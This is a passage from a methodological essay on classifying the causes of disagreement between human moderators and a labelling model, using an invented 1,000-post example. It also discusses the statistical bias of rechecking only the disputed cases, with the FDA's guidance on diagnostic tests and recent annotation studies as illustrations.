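| Reviewer error | No change | Withdraws her label | Give the model's label | Give the model's label | Seldom |
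| Competence gap | No change | Keeps her label | Give the reviewer's label | Give the reviewer's label | Seldom, as the text already settles the case |
| Unwritten practice | No change | Keeps her label | Split, or give the model's label | Give the reviewer's label | Yes, if the organisation wants the practice |
| Indeterminate text | No change | Keeps her label or wavers | Split | Split | Yes, once somebody chooses a reading |
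| Value difference | No change | Keeps her label | Split | Split | Only if people accept the choice |

The tests give almost the same results whether a disagreement comes from indeterminate text or from value differences. To tell them apart, the evaluator also has to state one reading of the rule and check who still objects.

### An invented batch of 1,000 posts

Suppose a platform draws 1,000 posts at random, and a reviewer and a model each label every post under the rule "Remove posts that praise violence". They agree on 820 posts and disagree on 180. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

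The evaluator first gives the model the threads that the reviewers saw, and the model switches to the reviewer's label on 20 posts. Rerunning the model without the threads confirms that its labels on these posts don't simply vary from run to run.

A few weeks later, the reviewers label the other 160 posts again without seeing their first labels or the model's. The evaluator mixes in 100 posts from the 820 so that the reviewers don't know which posts were disputed. They withdraw their first label on 40 of the disputed posts, which leaves 120.

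Three outsiders then label the 120 posts using only the written guideline. On 35 posts they all give the reviewer's label, so the written guideline was enough to decide these cases and the model got them wrong. On the other 85 they split or side with the model. The evaluator asks three of the reviewer's colleagues to label these 85 independently, and has the outsiders label them again after reading a file of past decisions. On 30 posts the colleagues and the outsiders all agree with the reviewer, so these disagreements come from unwritten practice. On the last 55 posts the outsiders still split.

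The platform decides to keep the practice and writes it down, which settles the 30. Its drafters then rewrite the rule with the 55 in mind, and everyone now agrees on 35 of them. Together, these changes remove 65 of the 180 disagreements, or 36%. The other 20 of the 55 may involve value differences or something that no drafter can define. For such cases, *Beyond Black-Box Labels* (2026) lists redesigning the distinctions between labels and collecting several perspectives on each item as alternatives to tightening the guideline.

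Redrafting can also create new disagreements. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for a task that asked whether a text concerned an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among the three coders rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached an alpha of 0.54 to 0.64 with the coders. But two small models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, did worse with the longer instructions. If a new guideline made the platform's model mislabel 1% of the 820 posts that had no disagreement, it would add about eight disagreements and reduce the gain from 65 to 57. The evaluator should therefore rerun all 1,000 posts after a redraft.

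The coders' improvement probably overstates how much redrafting helps a team, because they wrote the new codebook themselves and applied it to the same 100 texts they had labelled before. The models had no such advantage, so the new wording must explain at least part of the rise.

### Rechecking only the disputed posts

After the second round of labelling, the evaluator might report that reviewers were wrong on 40 of 180 posts, or 22%. That rate is misleading because it covers only posts on which somebody had already disagreed with the reviewer. The 100 agreed posts mixed into the round can be used to correct it. If the reviewers withdraw their labels on two of those, the same 2% rate across all 820 agreed posts gives about 16 more errors. The reviewers were then wrong on about 56 of 1,000 posts, or 5.6%.

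A sample of 100 gives only a rough estimate. Two withdrawals in 100 are compatible with about 5 to 57 errors in the 820. If a sample of 400 produced eight withdrawals, the range would narrow to between 8 and 32.

The model gave the same wrong label as the reviewers on each of those 16 or so posts, so none of them is among the 180 disagreements. If the platform bought a better model that labelled these posts correctly, they would become new disagreements and the agreement score would fall. The reviewers also won't catch a mistake on their second look if they make it both times, so the outsiders should read some of the agreed posts as well.

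Researchers who evaluate medical tests call the practice of rechecking only the disagreements *discrepant resolution*. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advised against it in 2007. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives an example in which 220 people take both a new test and an older, imperfect one. The results differ for nine people. The new test is wrong for eight of the 220, but for seven of those eight the older test gives the same wrong result. An investigator who re-examines only the nine differing cases will find one of the new test's eight errors. If she then corrects the older test's results for those cases, the apparent agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, although the new test is right for only 96.4% of people.

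Rechecking only the disputed cases never turns an agreed case into a disputed one, so even a coin toss would raise the apparent agreement. In the FDA's example, tossing a coin for each of the nine disputed cases would raise agreement to about 98% on average. The FDA accepts error rates from such a study only if investigators also check some of the cases on which the tests agreed, using a reliable standard.

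Evaluations of language models often skip this step. When Atasoy and colleagues rechecked reference labels for news summaries, they replaced only labels that at least one of the two models had not matched. On the smaller dataset, the measured accuracy of GPT-5 Mini rose by about 4 points and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash by about 9. If the two adjudicators still disagreed after a discussion, the final label was the majority among the adjudicators, the original label and the two models being evaluated. The adjudicators' votes cancelled out, so any label that both models had chosen became the final one. The vote can have affected at most 5 of the 41 rechecked cases on the smaller dataset and 17 of the 100 on the larger one, since the adjudicators agreed independently on the rest.

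Before summarising its results, *Evaluating PDPL Compliance in E-Commerce Websites* corrected four errors by its researchers that the model had revealed. Any error that the researchers and the model both made stayed in the results.

Other researchers have been more careful. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports 86 results on which a new test for respiratory infections differed from an established one. A third test agreed with the new test in 55 cases and with the established test in 31. The researchers did not reclassify any results, because they had used the third test only on the disputed samples and it could also be wrong.

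*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes a design closer to the one in the invented batch. Three annotators had scored texts for subjectivity, and on 220 texts one annotator's score was more than 50 points from the average of the other two. The researchers asked the same people to score these texts again, mixed with 30 control texts, and two of the three did so. The annotators' original scores were within three points of one another on only 14 of the controls, which is too few to estimate how often people change an undisputed score. If they did so 5% of the time, about half of all samples of 14 would contain no changes.

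### Posts with more than one cause

The invented batch has only two labels, so a reviewer who changes her label on a disputed post can only switch to the model's. If she wavers because the guideline leaves a question open, she may switch and seem to admit a mistake, and the post will then count as a reviewer error. The outsiders never see that post, because the evaluator sends them only the posts on which the reviewers kept their labels.

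To find out how often this happens, the evaluator can repeat part of the work in a different order. She takes every fifth post from each group that remained after the model received the threads, 32 posts in all. She starts with the outsiders and the colleagues, and considers the reviewers' second labels only afterward.

| Cause recorded | Second look first | Outsiders first |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer error | 8 | 5 |
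| Competence gap | 7 | 7 |
| Unwritten practice | 6 | 6 |
| Outsiders split | 11 | 14 |

The outsiders split on three of the eight posts whose labels the reviewers had withdrawn. Neither order of applying the tests is wrong for these three, because the reviewer gave a label she would not defend and the text also allowed either answer.

Scaled up to the full batch, the second order gives 25 reviewer errors instead of 40, and 70 posts with an open text instead of 55. If drafters could settle the same proportion of the 70, redrafting would remove about 75 disagreements. That is closer to what redrafting would achieve alone, while the lower figure of 65 is what it adds after the reviewers have corrected their labels. The sample of eight posts is very small, though, so the true number of posts with both causes could be anywhere from about 5 to 28 of the 40.

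Running the first test later would also change the figures. The post about the burned depot, for example, counts as unequal inputs because the evaluator supplies the threads first, but it would have counted as unwritten practice if she had started with the past decisions. She can avoid much of this problem by running every test on the small sample, listing each post under every cause that applies, and reporting a range for each cause.

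Published studies usually give each disagreement a single category. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) compares the disease names a model marks in text with reference labels, and puts each discrepancy in the first of four categories that fits. The first category is a wrong disease type and the second is a wrong boundary. If the model marks too many words and also chooses the wrong type, the case counts only as a wrong type, so the number of boundary mismatches understates how often the model got the boundaries wrong.

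### Studies that combine several tests

Nakamura and colleagues come closest to applying the whole procedure to one dataset, because they combined their panels with repeated runs, alternative prompts and, for one task, a rewritten codebook. But no coder labelled the same text twice under the same codebook, so they cannot tell a coder's slip from a reading the coder would repeat. Their coders also had no shared practice, so the study cannot test whether outsiders disagree because they lack one.

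Nakamura and colleagues recommend that researchers first have people code a small random sample and revise the codebook. Several models then label more texts, and people review those on which the models disagree. This repeats until clearer instructions no longer resolve the disagreements. The random sample guards against the selection problem because it includes texts on which the models agree. Nakamura and colleagues also advise dropping any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with one another, since it may be incapable or bad at following instructions. This step is riskier for a moderation team with unwritten practices, because a capable model given only the written rules could fail the test by following them.

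Some researchers redraft the guideline before diagnosing disagreements. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot items to find gaps in its guideline, revised it, and then had five people label every item. It interprets the remaining disagreements as genuine differences rather than a product of unclear rules, citing as evidence that all five annotators gave different labels on only about 1% of items.

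That is weak evidence, because unclear wording rarely allows five different answers. If a guideline allowed two labels on every item, the annotators could split three to two every time and never give five different labels. Even five people picking at random from five labels would all differ on only 3.8% of items. People who took no part in the pilot would provide a better test, since the annotators may also have learned things from the questions and answers that were never added to the written guideline.

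In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) dealt with unequal inputs before looking at disagreements. Native speakers labelled just under 3,000 Reddit comments in six languages and saw each one within its thread. The researchers found that the apparent disagreements often reflected defensible alternative interpretations. The first question was whether a comment "might be (perceived as) potentially toxic", which leaves a lot to the labeller's judgement, so a narrower question might have settled some of the disagreements.

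*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) uses two kinds of second opinion on the same disputes about factual errors in medical answers. A medical expert relies on professional judgement, while a fact-checker compares the text with authoritative published sources. Both judge the text before reading the comments of the original annotator and the model. This order should make them less likely to adopt a model's argument than the adjudicators in the study by Atasoy and colleagues, who saw the models' reasons from the start.

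*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) offers a broader framework, with five sources of annotation problems: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity. The list does not include unwritten practice as a separate source, although Harvey and colleagues warn that annotators can agree because they all follow ambiguous instructions in the same way. The framework is based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had experience of annotation projects, so nobody yet knows how well it sorts the disagreements in an actual dataset.

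### Which test to run first

The full procedure takes a lot of time. In the invented batch, the second look takes 260 labels (160 disputed posts and 100 agreed ones). The outsiders' first reading takes 360, and the last comparison, in which three colleagues and three outsiders each label the same 85 posts, takes 510. At a minute per label, that is almost 19 hours of work, not counting the time to read past decisions or redraft the rule.

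Giving the model the missing threads should come first, because it takes almost no work if the platform has stored them, and every later result is hard to interpret without it. Among the tests that need people, the outsiders' reading of the written guideline probably gives the most information for the effort. It separates posts that the text settles from posts that it doesn't, which is what a drafter most needs to know. If the outsiders all side with the reviewer, that also suggests the model is the source of the problem.

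Three of the outsiders could label a random sample of 50 disputed posts in two and a half hours. That would be enough for the evaluator to estimate how often they disagree with each other to within about 14 percentage points. A panel of models would be cheaper, but models often share mistakes, so it is better used to choose posts for people to read.

The second look is the better starting point for a platform that can't easily hire outsiders or show them its users' posts. Its own reviewers can do the work in a little over four hours. The evaluator needs to include the agreed posts and treat the number of withdrawn labels as an upper estimate of the disagreements caused by reviewer error alone.
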